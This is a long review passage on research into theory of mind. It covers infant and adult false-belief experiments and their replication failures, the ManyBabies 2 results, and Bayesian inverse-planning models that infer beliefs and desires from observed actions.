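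Adults can say what someone believes when asked, so researchers use other measures to find out whether they keep track of beliefs when nobody asks them to. Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress introduced one such test in *The social sense* (2010). *Principles of belief acquisition. How we read other minds* (Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. Participants watch films in which a Smurf puts a ball on a table. The ball rolls behind a small screen and either stays there or rolls away, and the Smurf leaves. The ball may then move again. When the Smurf returns, the screen drops, and participants press a button as fast as they can if the ball is there. The ball is there in half the films regardless of what happened before, so neither the participant's belief nor the Smurf's helps predict whether it will be.

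Participants responded faster when they expected to see the ball. Surprisingly, in films where they did not expect to see it, they were faster if the Smurf expected it than if he did not. Kovács and colleagues concluded that adults automatically register a bystander's belief and that this belief affects their own responses. They also reported that a bystander's belief had a similar influence on how long seven-month-olds looked.

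This measure can show that the Smurf's belief affects observers who have no reason to think about it, but not that they use the belief to explain or predict anything, because the Smurf does nothing after he returns.

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued in 2015 that the differences in reaction time came from the timing of an attention check and had nothing to do with beliefs. Participants also had to press a key when the Smurf left, and he left at different times in different films. A later direct test by Al Kaddouri and colleagues did not support this explanation, and several other teams have replicated the original effect with different films.

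### Four explanations of the early results

Baillargeon, Leslie and others conclude from the infant results that children can attribute false beliefs by their second year. They argue that three-year-olds fail the verbal tasks because answering a question makes extra demands, which infants who are only watching don't face. Their main evidence is that different methods gave similar results. Toddlers also seemed to take an adult's false belief into account when deciding how to help. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) reported that toddlers judged agents by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location kept the agents from producing a good outcome.

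But the meta-analysis of verbal tasks found little sign of a hidden understanding in the youngest children, and Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer an explanation that doesn't assume one. They propose that toddlers first understand beliefs practically, by responding appropriately to a misinformed person they are interacting with, and only at preschool age become able to judge that the person's view of the world is wrong. Their account fits the helping experiments better than the films, where the child doesn't interact with the agent.

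#### Two systems

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two ways of tracking beliefs. One is flexible but slow and demanding, and children need years to develop it. The other is fast and makes few demands on memory or attention, so infants and busy adults can use it, and perhaps apes can too. But it represents something simpler than a belief, which they call a "registration". Roughly speaking, an agent registers an object at the place where she last had it in view. If Mara registers her keys at the left drawer, an observer who doesn't represent her picture of the kitchen can still predict that she will go there.

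A registration connects an agent, an object and a place, but doesn't include how the agent thinks of the object. The fast system should track Mara's mistake about where her keys are, but not her failure to realise that her brother moved them. Apperly and Butterfill call this restriction a "signature limit", and it makes their theory testable. Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported this limit in 2013. Children and adults looked to the correct place when an agent was wrong about an object's location, but not when he was wrong about its identity, although adults could answer the question about identity in words.

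The theory also explains why Clements and Perner's three-year-olds looked at one exit and named the other. Senju and colleagues found in 2009 that autistic adults did not reliably look ahead to where an agent with a false belief would act, which suggested that the fast system can fail even in people who have learned to answer verbal questions. But the evidence for the limit is mixed. Rose Scott and Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds could take account of a false belief about an object's identity. If they are right, either the fast system is less limited than Apperly and Butterfill think or infants have more than the fast system.

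#### Attention and memory

Cecilia Heyes argued in two 2014 papers that these results may come from general processes of attention and memory, which she called "submentalizing", without the children attributing mental states to anyone. In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, infants may look longer at whichever arrangement of shapes, colours and movements differs more from what they remember. In Southgate's films, the ringing phone and the woman's sudden turn may distract the child, who then remembers poorly what the puppet did next. A distracted child would look where the ball was before the interruption, which is also where the woman would look for it.

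Researchers can test Heyes's account by replacing the agents with objects that move in the same way but have no minds. Krupenye and colleagues did this with their ape films, at her suggestion, and the apes no longer tended to look at the correct place. This is evidence against her explanation of the ape results, but it is weaker than it first appears. The apes made far fewer anticipatory looks at the objects, so the experimenters had less chance of detecting any preference.

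#### Knowledge before belief

In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Phillips and colleagues argue that children understand knowledge before belief, the reverse of the order that would be natural if knowledge is a kind of true belief. A person can only know what is true, so an observer who attributes knowledge just has to keep track of which facts the person shares, without representing a false alternative. Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys and apes distinguish a knowing competitor from an ignorant one but fail tests of false belief, and that young children talk correctly about knowledge before they talk correctly about belief.

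An infant who understands only knowledge and ignorance could still pass most of these experiments. Suppose she thinks the woman doesn't know where the watermelon is, and she expects ignorant people to get things wrong. She'll be surprised when the woman reaches into the correct box, just as she would be if she thought the woman had a false belief. An observer who attributes a false belief should expect one particular wrong choice, but with only two boxes, an observer who expects any mistake will make the same prediction.

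### The attempts to repeat Southgate's experiment

By 2018, several laboratories had tried to repeat these experiments and failed. Schuwerk and colleagues filmed their own version of Southgate's scenes and showed it to 48 two- and three-year-olds. They excluded 27 who did not look at the correct window in the second training film, in which the woman's belief was true, and one who looked at neither window in the test. Of the remaining 20, only seven looked first at the correct window when her belief was false. A stricter, preregistered attempt with 78 children aged 25 months also failed. The same procedure worked with 115 adults, although many of them also failed to anticipate correctly in the training films.

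Southgate and Csibra, who wrote the 2007 study with Senju, took part in the closest repetition. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) used the original films but replaced the telephone with a bell, because children in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone. The researchers tested 80 children in Copenhagen and 80 in Budapest, all about two years old. After exclusions for procedural errors, inattention and a lack of looks at the crucial moment, 90 children remained.

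In the second training film, the woman knew where the ball was and was about to reach for it. Only 49 of the 90 participants (54%) looked at the correct side first. Kampis and colleagues followed the original method and analysed the false-belief film only for those 49. Twenty-two of them (45%) looked at the correct side, which is about what guessing would produce. Fewer than half were correct in each version of the film (15 of 31 in one and 7 of 18 in the other).

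As Kampis and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show whether children understand false beliefs, because the children didn't anticipate the woman's action even when her belief was true. They conclude that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, and that their own result isn't evidence that two-year-olds can't.

The original experiment may have had the same problem. In 2007, 20 of 31 children looked at the correct window in the second training film, and Southgate, Senju and Csibra took those 20 to be predicting the woman's action. But if all 31 had looked at one of the windows at random, 20 or more would have chosen the correct one about 7% of the time. So many of the 20 may have just been looking around or reacting to the lights.

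People can also predict an action without looking towards where it will happen. In an experiment by Lu Wang and Alan Leslie, adults looked at the correct window when the object had left the scene, but not when it was still in the other box. Adults surely know where someone with a false belief will search in either case, so where they looked did not reliably show what they predicted. Presumably the same can happen with children.

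FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* lists three attempts to repeat Southgate's experiment and marks all three as failures. One is the study by Kampis and colleagues. In another, Louisa Kulke and colleagues did not find the full original pattern. In the third, Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy added a spoken narration and still did not find the original pattern.

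Kulke and Rakoczy also surveyed 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues report in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that failed and partial replications in the survey outnumbered successful ones whatever the method. The survey counted results without estimating effect sizes, so it can't show how large any real effect might be. Still, supporters of early belief attribution had relied on agreement between methods, which now looks much weaker.

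In some of the partial successes, participants responded correctly when the agent had a true belief and at chance when she had a false one. Lindsey Powell and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the findings that replicate are those that require participants only to distinguish knowing from not knowing. If so, the replication record would support Phillips's view that knowledge comes first.

### ManyBabies 2

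The disagreement led researchers on different sides to design an experiment together. ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that repeats important infant studies on a large scale, and its second project, ManyBabies 2, concerns theory of mind. The project includes researchers who ran the original studies, successful replications and failed replications. They decided to start by testing whether people distinguish an agent who knows something from one who doesn't, because a test that can't detect this is of little use for studying false beliefs.

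New animated films show a bear chasing another character. The other character runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside that exit. The bear follows it into the tunnel. While the bear is out of sight for four seconds, an eye tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. In pilot studies, about 69% of first looks by both toddlers and adults went to the exit where the bear would come out, a clear improvement on earlier films.

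Each participant watched four films like this and then two test films. In the test films, the character first hides in one box and then moves to the other. The knowing bear leaves for a moment but sees every move. The ignorant bear sees the character enter the tunnel, goes away, and comes back only when it is already in the second box. So the ignorant bear has no belief about which box the character is in. **ManyBabies 2 compared knowledge with ignorance, and it did not test false belief.**

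The full manuscript appears in the doctoral dissertation of one of the researchers, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025). The final sample had 703 adults from 34 laboratories and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months from 37 laboratories. The main analysis used only the first test film each participant saw. The percentages below, derived from the coefficients of the fitted models, show how much participants favoured the exit beside the hidden character, with 50% meaning no preference.

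| Group and measure | Knowing bear | Ignorant bear | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% | over 1,000 |
| Adults, share of looking time | 58% | 38% | over 1,000 |
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% | 2.4 |
| Toddlers, share of looking time | 56% | 66% | 21.2 |

Adults looked at the hidden character's exit more when the bear knew the character was there, as the researchers had predicted. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The adults' data are over a thousand times more probable if the bear's knowledge makes a difference than if it makes none.

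Toddlers did the opposite, looking at that exit more when the bear was ignorant. The evidence from their first looks was weak, but the evidence from looking time was strong by the researchers' own standard. So toddlers seem to have treated the two bears differently, but not in the way that an observer who understood ignorance should.

Nobody has a good explanation for this yet. Toddlers may have been losing interest. In the fitted model, the share of their first looks that were correct fell from about 75% in the first training film to 61% in the fourth, while the adults' share rose from 47% to 74%. The ignorant bear was also away for longer than the knowing one. The researchers accepted this difference because a long, uneventful absence would have interrupted the knowing bear's film. While the ignorant bear was away, toddlers had only the other character to watch, so they may have remembered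 better where it went and looked at its exit whatever they thought about the bear.

Schuwerk and colleagues warned in their plan that a negative result would be hard to interpret. They had designed the films to be comparable with later films about true and false beliefs, so the character had to move twice. Toddlers might still distinguish knowledge from ignorance in a simpler film with one move. Zimmer's dissertation also reports a different kind of experiment, in which children of 27 and 36 months distinguished the verbs "know" and "think" by where they looked and favoured the more certain speaker. That experiment tested whether children notice how sure someone sounds, which is different from working out what someone has seen.

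The toddlers' result is awkward for Phillips's view that knowledge and ignorance should be the easy case. It is just as awkward for those who think toddlers attribute full beliefs, and for Apperly and Butterfill, since even a registration depends on what the agent has encountered. All of them can reasonably reply that the films were too complicated, but they still lack the evidence they hoped the project would supply.

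When the bear was ignorant, adults looked mostly at the wrong exit, even though the bear had no more reason to choose it than the right one. They seem to have expected ignorance to lead to mistakes. So if adults also look at the wrong exit in the next stage, when the bear has a false belief, that alone won't show that they attributed the belief. Researchers would need to show that adults look there more than they do when the bear is ignorant, or add a third exit.

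The group has planned the comparison of true and false beliefs, but the manuscript contains no results from it. Zimmer described the knowledge study as under review in 2025. The preprint by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) has the same title as the plan. In February 2026, Lancaster University's repository still listed the preprint as not peer-reviewed.

### What a bystander can see and do

The reaction-time effect has replicated more reliably than the infant results. More recent experiments have tested what the effect depends on, particularly whether the bystander must be able to act on the ball or see it.

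In *Visibly constraining an agent modulates observers' automatic false-belief tracking*, Low, Edwards and Butterfill (2020) started from the finding that watching someone who could act prepares the observer's own body to act. If people predict a bystander's movements from his beliefs, they may press the button faster because they, like him, are getting ready to reach for the ball. In that case, the effect should disappear when he can't reach for anything.

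They tested this on 137 adults. In one version, the agent came back with his arms and upper body tightly wrapped in a white sheet. In another, he came back free. In a third, the same amount of sheet hung loosely over him, so he looked strange but could still move. When participants didn't expect the ball, the agent's belief that it was there made them about 5% faster if he was free and about 6% faster if the sheet was loose. If he was bound, they were only about 2% faster, which was not statistically significant.

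The experiment supports the idea, but not strongly. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both, and when Low and colleagues compared the effect's size across the three groups, they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.16). The evidence that the effect was absent for the bound agent was also very weak (Bayes factor = 1.16). Participants may also have tracked his belief as usual without it affecting their fingers, since he appeared in the sheet only after he had formed the belief.

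Butterfill also worked on the later study by Pascarelli and colleagues, who ran six experiments with 35 adults in each. Participants in the first three heard nothing about beliefs. The first experiment repeated the original effect. In the third, the Smurf stood inside a clear plastic cage from the beginning, and participants who didn't expect the ball were still faster when he believed it was there. On its own, this would mean that the effect didn't depend on his being free to act. But when participants did expect the ball, they were slower if he expected it too, which neither theory predicts. Pascarelli and colleagues therefore concluded that the cage experiments were not evidence of belief tracking, at least until someone explains the reversal.

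In the second experiment, which produced the most troubling result, the Smurf put the ball down and turned his back, so he couldn't see where it rolled. If participants were tracking what he believed, the ball's movements behind him should not have affected their speed. Yet they were about 10% faster when the Smurf, had he been watching, would have expected the ball based on its position before he left. The effect was at least as large as when he could see.

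One possible conclusion is that something in the films other than the agent's beliefs produces the effect, as Heyes suspected. Another is that people do track beliefs automatically but don't check whether the agent could see. That would be a problem for the two-systems account in its present form, because a registration depends on an encounter, and the Smurf never encountered the ball in its new place.

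The fifth experiment makes the first conclusion harder to accept. The Smurf again had his back to the ball, but this time participants sometimes had to say whether he thought it was behind the screen. In 61% of cases they answered as if he had been watching, compared with 76% in the version where he was. So some of them made the same mistake when they were deliberately thinking about his beliefs. Pascarelli and colleagues suggest that, in a busy scene, people may assume that someone close to an event knows the basic facts about it. Under Dennett's rule, an observer attributes the truths that an agent's experience has made available, and these participants seem to have counted being in the room as enough experience.

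## Inferring beliefs and desires together from actions, 2006–2026

In most false-belief tasks, the observer already knows what the agent wants. Maxi wants his chocolate, so the observer only has to work out where he thinks it is. In everyday life an observer often knows neither the belief nor the desire, and many combinations of the two could explain a single action, as Bennett pointed out in 1978. Since 2006, researchers based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built models that calculate how probable each combination is given the observed action, and have compared the results with people's ratings.

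*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. The obvious explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and have come to use the night drop box.

### From efficient action to inverse planning

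The models assume that an agent will reach its goal by the most efficient route available, and infants seem to expect this too. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the circle made the same jump than if it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues reported that ten-month-olds also infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it.

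Gergely and Csibra thought infants could do this without attributing mental states, by relating the action to the goal and the physical obstacles in the way. Such an observer uses the actual situation, as Bennett's two-year-old does, and will make wrong predictions about an agent who is mistaken about that situation.

In 2006, Noah Goodman and colleagues modelled mistaken agents by comparing two theories that a child might hold about Maxi. In the first, his belief always matches the facts, and in the second, it depends on what he has seen. The second theory is more complex, so a rational learner should adopt it only after seeing enough behaviour that the first explains badly. The model gave theory-theorists a precise version of their claim that children revise a theory, but several of its parameters applied only to that task.

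In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a more general method, inverse planning. A planning algorithm takes a goal and a map and returns an efficient route. In inverse planning, the observer starts from the route and infers which goal would have made it a good plan. The 2009 model assumed that the agent knew the whole map, so it could not represent false beliefs. The 2011 model dropped that assumption, and its name, Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), now covers a family of similar models. In a doctoral thesis titled *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) also applied the approach to figures that chase or flee from each other.

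### Bayes' rule for beliefs and desires

The fullest statement of the model is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). For an agent who looks around once, updates its belief and then acts, the observer's inference is

Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*).

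The vertical bar means "given", and the symbols stand for the following:

- *A* is the action that the observer sees.
- *S* is the situation, which includes the state of the world and where the agent is.
- *P* is the agent's percept, meaning what it sees from there.
- *B*₀ is the agent's belief before it looks, *B*₁ is its belief afterwards, and *B* is the two together. Each belief is a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be.
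- *D* is the agent's desires, expressed as a number (a utility) for each outcome. Every step the agent takes costs it a little utility.

The last term, Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*), is the prior, or how probable the observer thought each combination was before seeing the action. Pr(*P* | *S*) is how likely the agent is to see a particular thing in that situation. In the model, the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight. Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) describes how the agent rationally updates its belief. Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) is how likely the agent is to choose the action, given what it now believes and wants. These conditional probabilities represent the causal links that Wellman and Bartsch had described in words.

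The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of beliefs, desires, percepts and situations, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one. In a longer episode, the modelled agent looks, updates its beliefs and chooses an action at every step. Engineers call this description of an agent a partially observable Markov decision process.

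The agent doesn't always choose the best action. Its choices follow a "softmax" rule:

Pr(*a* | *B*₁, *D*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′)).

Here *U*(*a*) is the utility the agent can expect from action *a* given its beliefs and desires, and the sum runs over every action *a*′ open to it. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is zero, the agent picks at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the best action. With β at 2.5, the value that best fitted the first experiment in the 2017 paper, an action worth one unit more than another is about twelve times as likely. The agent can therefore choose a worse action, but it rarely chooses a much worse one.

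Because *S* is also on the left-hand side, an observer can learn about the world from what someone does. If a student walks behind a building to look for a food truck and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes.

### A worked example

Suppose Mara keeps chocolate in box A and crackers in box B, and her brother swaps them. She opens box A, where the crackers now are. An observer thinks beforehand that she prefers chocolate with a probability of 0.8 and crackers with a probability of 0.2. The observer also thinks that she acts on her beliefs and desires with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise opens the other box by a slip. (These numbers are invented, and a fixed 0.9 replaces the softmax rule to keep the arithmetic short.)

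How probable a false belief is beforehand depends on whether she saw the swap. If she was probably out of the room, the observer might set this prior, *F*, at 0.9. If she was probably watching, *F* might be 0.05. There are four ways in which she could come to open box A:

| Explanation | Product to calculate | Probability if she probably missed the swap | Probability if she probably saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
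| She has a false belief, wants chocolate and acts on this | *F* × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.936 | 0.127 |
| She has a false belief, wants crackers and slips | *F* × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| She knows about the swap, wants crackers and acts on this | (1 − *F*) × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.602 |
| She knows about the swap, wants chocolate and slips | (1 − *F*) × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.268 |

In the first case, the four products are 0.648, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.008, which add up to 0.692. The two that involve a false belief make up about 0.96 of the total. In the second case, the probability of a false belief is only about 0.13, compared with about 0.60 for an unexpected desire for crackers and about 0.27 for a slip. Mara did the same thing in both cases, which differ only in how likely she was to have seen the swap.

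The action also changes the observer's view of her desires. If she probably missed the swap, opening box A raises the probability that she prefers chocolate from 0.80 to 0.95. If she probably saw it, the same action lowers that probability to 0.39. In the second case, an observer who assumed she wanted chocolate would overestimate the probability that she has a false belief (0.32 instead of 0.13), because the observer would not consider the best alternative explanation, that she prefers something else. The models therefore infer beliefs and desires together.

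### The food trucks

To test BToM, Baker and his colleagues showed people animations of a hungry student walking across a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building until he can see the far spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

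Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, even though no Mexican truck appears in the animation. They also judged that he had set out falsely believing that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. BToM makes the same inferences. Walking past the Korean truck takes effort, which makes sense only if he hoped for something better, and he turned away from the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he had hoped for.

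In Experiment 1 of the 2017 paper, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed, before he set out, was in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios, which differed in their buildings, trucks, starting point and path. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

The 2011 paper had found the same gap and suggested a reason for it. Someone who wants a drink moves a hand towards the glass, but no movement shows as directly what the person believes is in it. Beliefs are also more sensitive to the details of a scene. In the 2017 analysis, small changes in the layout affected ratings of belief but hardly affected ratings of desire, as the model predicted.

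In Experiment 2, 176 people recruited online watched an agent move among three hallways and inferred which of three food carts was in each. Only the agent could see the carts. Participants knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario, he looked into the north hallway, went to look in the west hallway, and returned to eat in the north. Most participants concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west but closed, and C was in the east. Across 19 scenarios, each with six possible arrangements of the carts, the correlation between the model's predictions and participants' ratings was 0.91.

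Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, also left out the agent's behaviour. People who find a chewed pencil may infer that someone was anxious. The model uses the traces an absent person left behind to reconstruct what they did, then infers their state of mind from those actions. It predicted participants' judgments better than a simple model that linked cues directly to mental states.

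### How well BToM does against simpler models

Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three alternatives. In TrueBelief, the agent always knows where everything is. In NoCost, walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out beliefs and desires and predicts ratings directly from whether the agent moved towards or away from each place. The table shows the typical correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings in scenarios not used to fit the model.

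| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Cart locations (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to do badly on beliefs, since it can only predict that the student believes what is true. Its failure is good evidence that participants attributed false beliefs rather than simply reporting where the trucks were, but it is little evidence of how they arrived at those attributions. NoCost is more informative. Its student can hold false beliefs but has no reason to avoid a detour, so his willingness to make one reveals very little about what he expected to find.

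MotionHeuristic is the most serious rival, because it matched BToM on beliefs. Participants could have produced most of their belief ratings with a simple rule such as "if he walks towards the far spot, he thinks there is a truck there". Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions fall mostly into two clusters, whereas people's ratings are more finely graded. The heuristic also needed ten weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, while BToM used the same principles in both, with only β fitted.

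These replies support the general claim that people reason from some model of how agents see and plan, since no single set of cues did well on all three kinds of judgment. But they don't rule out a shortcut for judging beliefs in particular. Experiment 2 can't settle this because participants judged where the carts were, not what the agent believed. MotionHeuristic was also a very simple set of cues, and a neural network trained on many examples might do better. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that people could use something like such a network to make routine inferences quickly.

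The evidence about beliefs therefore comes mainly from 16 people rating one kind of scene. The 2011 and 2017 papers apparently analyze the same ratings, since both describe 73 scenarios and 17 volunteers (six women and eleven men, one of whom was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions). The scenarios are also not independent tests, because they fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck". When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, BToM's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's ratings of desires (a partial correlation of 0.07) and a weak one with their ratings of beliefs (0.28).

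The experimenters excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the 2017 analysis. In those five, the student took the longer way round a building to look at the far spot, even though a shorter way was open. No belief about the trucks or preference among them makes that route sensible. The 2011 analysis had included scenarios of this kind, and they accounted for most of its largest errors. It is fair to exclude them from a test of how people interpret rational agents, but real agents often plan badly, and BToM does not explain how participants rated this student's beliefs.

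Another objection is that nobody could do these calculations in their head. Even computers can't find the best plan for such an agent unless the problem is small or specially structured. Baker and colleagues answer that their theory is about what people compute, not how they compute it, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. An observer might first treat all the student's possible beliefs as equally likely, work out his desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to work out what he believed at the start. This would give much the same ratings with less computation.

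That answer is reasonable, but it means that a good fit doesn't show which of the older theories of how people attribute beliefs is right. An observer could judge how likely an action is, given a belief and a desire, by applying a theory of how people plan, as Gopnik and Wellman would say, or by planning from the other person's position, as Goldman would say. Both methods could produce the same number for Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*).

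BToM also doesn't fully capture the point of view from which an agent holds a belief. Someone can believe that the morning star is less beautiful than the evening star, without realising that both are Venus. But in every state of the world to which BToM assigns a probability, the morning star and the evening star are the same object. Baker and colleagues call it an open question whether BToM can be extended to such beliefs.

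### Children and the bunny's detour

In most false-belief tasks, children predict what someone will do, whereas BToM describes inference from actions to beliefs and desires. Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, gave children aged three to six a version of the food-truck task. A hungry bunny points vaguely at three fruits in a tree and says he wants "that one". He knocks them all down, and one lands where he can see it. The other two roll behind a wall, where one of them falls out of sight.

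Each child saw the bunny take one of three paths: straight to the visible fruit, round the wall to take the fruit there, or round the wall to see the fruit there and then back to the visible one. The experimenter then asked which fruit was his favourite and which he liked least, but not what he believed. But on the third path, his detour makes sense only if he thought the missing fruit might be behind the wall, and in that case the missing fruit is his favourite.

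Richardson and colleagues compared the answers of 103 children and 54 adults with three models. In the simplest, the bunny's favourite is whatever he ends up with. The second takes account of his desires and the effort he makes, but assumes he knows where everything is. The third is Bayesian theory of mind (BToM). The answers of three- and four-year-olds fit the simplest model best (correlation 0.90, against 0.72 for BToM). Those of five- and six-year-olds fit the second model best (0.90, against 0.81 for BToM), and those of adults fit BToM best (0.94).

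The adults' answers correlated almost as well with the desire model (0.92), because two of the three paths make sense without considering what the bunny believed. Only the detour requires considering its belief, and on that path older participants were clearly more likely to name the missing fruit. Five- and six-year-olds were only somewhat more likely to do so than younger children, although most children of that age can predict where Maxi will look. This fits what Perner and colleagues found in Salzburg, where children did not find it easier to explain an action than to predict one.

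Richardson and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the improvement. Inferring a belief and a desire at once may require a more developed theory of mind than prediction does. Older children may expect more efficiency from others, and so think a detour needs explaining. Or younger children may be able to make the inference but not yet able to disregard the obvious fact of which fruit the bunny took. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, and since it included nobody between seven and adulthood, it can't show when children catch up with adults.

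### Sentences about beliefs

In the food-truck experiments, participants chose from a short list of possible beliefs, but in ordinary life people describe beliefs in sentences, some of them complicated. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked how people judge whether such a sentence is true of someone they are watching. Observers watched a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were in closed boxes. Only the player knew what was in the boxes. At several points, the observers rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

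In a maze game, a player tries to reach a gem and may first need to fetch keys from boxes. If he needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, he presumably doesn't believe that it contains one. A program infers the player's goal and beliefs from his path. A language model (an AI system trained to continue text) translates each sentence about his beliefs into a logical formula, and the program then calculates how probable the formula is. In a test with 100 participants and 18 mazes, these probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings of the sentences. The correlation was only 0.04 for a model that expected the player always to move closer to his gem, without fetching keys first.

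The ratings differed from standard Bayesian reasoning in one respect. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more possible mazes than "a red key in box 1", so before any evidence it should be the more probable of the two. Participants ignored this. Their ratings were closer to a measure of how much better the player's actions fit the sentence than its denial:

Pr(actions | sentence) / [Pr(actions | sentence) + Pr(actions | denial)].

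With no evidence either way, this comes to 0.5. Ying and colleagues think this is a sensible way to use the word "believes", since people may be reluctant to say that someone believes something unless that person's behaviour supports it. By the same reasoning, observers may hesitate to attribute a belief even when they think it is quite likely.

Because the player knew everything, that experiment could not include false beliefs. A follow-up by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, included them by using mazes in which the player may not know where the keys are. One group of participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, and another group rated them. Suppose the player walks directly to box 3 and finds it empty. The sentence "The player thought that the blue key must be in box 3" becomes more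 probable as he approaches the box, and stays probable after he looks inside. The model separately tracks his present belief, which changes as soon as he sees that the box is empty.

The follow-up defines common words as thresholds on the probability that an agent assigns to something. An agent "believes" something if that probability is at least 0.75, is "certain" of it at 0.95, and thinks it "might" be so at 0.20. An agent "knows" something if the agent believes it and it is true. An agent "doesn't know" something if it is true and the agent doesn't believe it, which covers both ignorance and false belief, as the phrase does in casual speech. Ying and colleagues report that the model's predictions correlated highly with people's ratings, including ratings of false beliefs.

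They chose the limits to fit those ratings, so the numbers describe how these participants judged this game and may not hold elsewhere. Still, the limits show how a false belief can be a matter of degree. If Harold thought there was a 60% chance that the library was open, he was too optimistic, but by this definition he did not falsely believe it was open.

In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use such inferences to decide what to do. Participants looked for a hidden amulet in a maze. At each step they could search for themselves, or pay less to watch another player who knew where the amulets were. They tended to watch only while the other player's likely goal made his route informative. The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the number of steps they watched. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted,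 possibly because they wanted to be sure that the other player's last move wasn't a mistake.

### One theory or many models

Each of these experiments has its own model, with its own list of possible worlds, actions and costs. A sceptic could say that the researchers do the hardest part themselves by deciding what the observer should consider. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes that people use something like a programming language across situations, and can quickly write a model in it for the situation in front of them. Its candidate is memo, an existing language with built-in terms for an agent's thinking, choosing and observing.

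In one memo example, Zoe wants to meet Ali, who chooses a bar by weighing its quality against its distance from his workplace. If she finds him at a particular bar, she can infer that he probably works nearby and choose a bar near there the next evening. Her second choice depends on an inference about Ali that she made after her first. A few lines of memo can represent this, but no single network of fixed probabilities can. This makes memo a convenient notation for theories of mind, but showing that people think with the same building blocks would take separate evidence.

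Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, took a more practical approach to the problem of what to consider. Their participants read short stories, such as one about two people who buy a burrito from a food truck and take bites from it in turn. To interpret this, a reader has to think of what the pair could have done instead, such as fetching a knife or not sharing at all. The researchers had a language model list these alternatives and rate each one for effort, for how well it satisfied the pair's goal, and for how much it exposed them to each other. An inverse-planning model then used the ratings. Its utility for an action is, leaving out the weights on each term,

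desire × goal satisfaction − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

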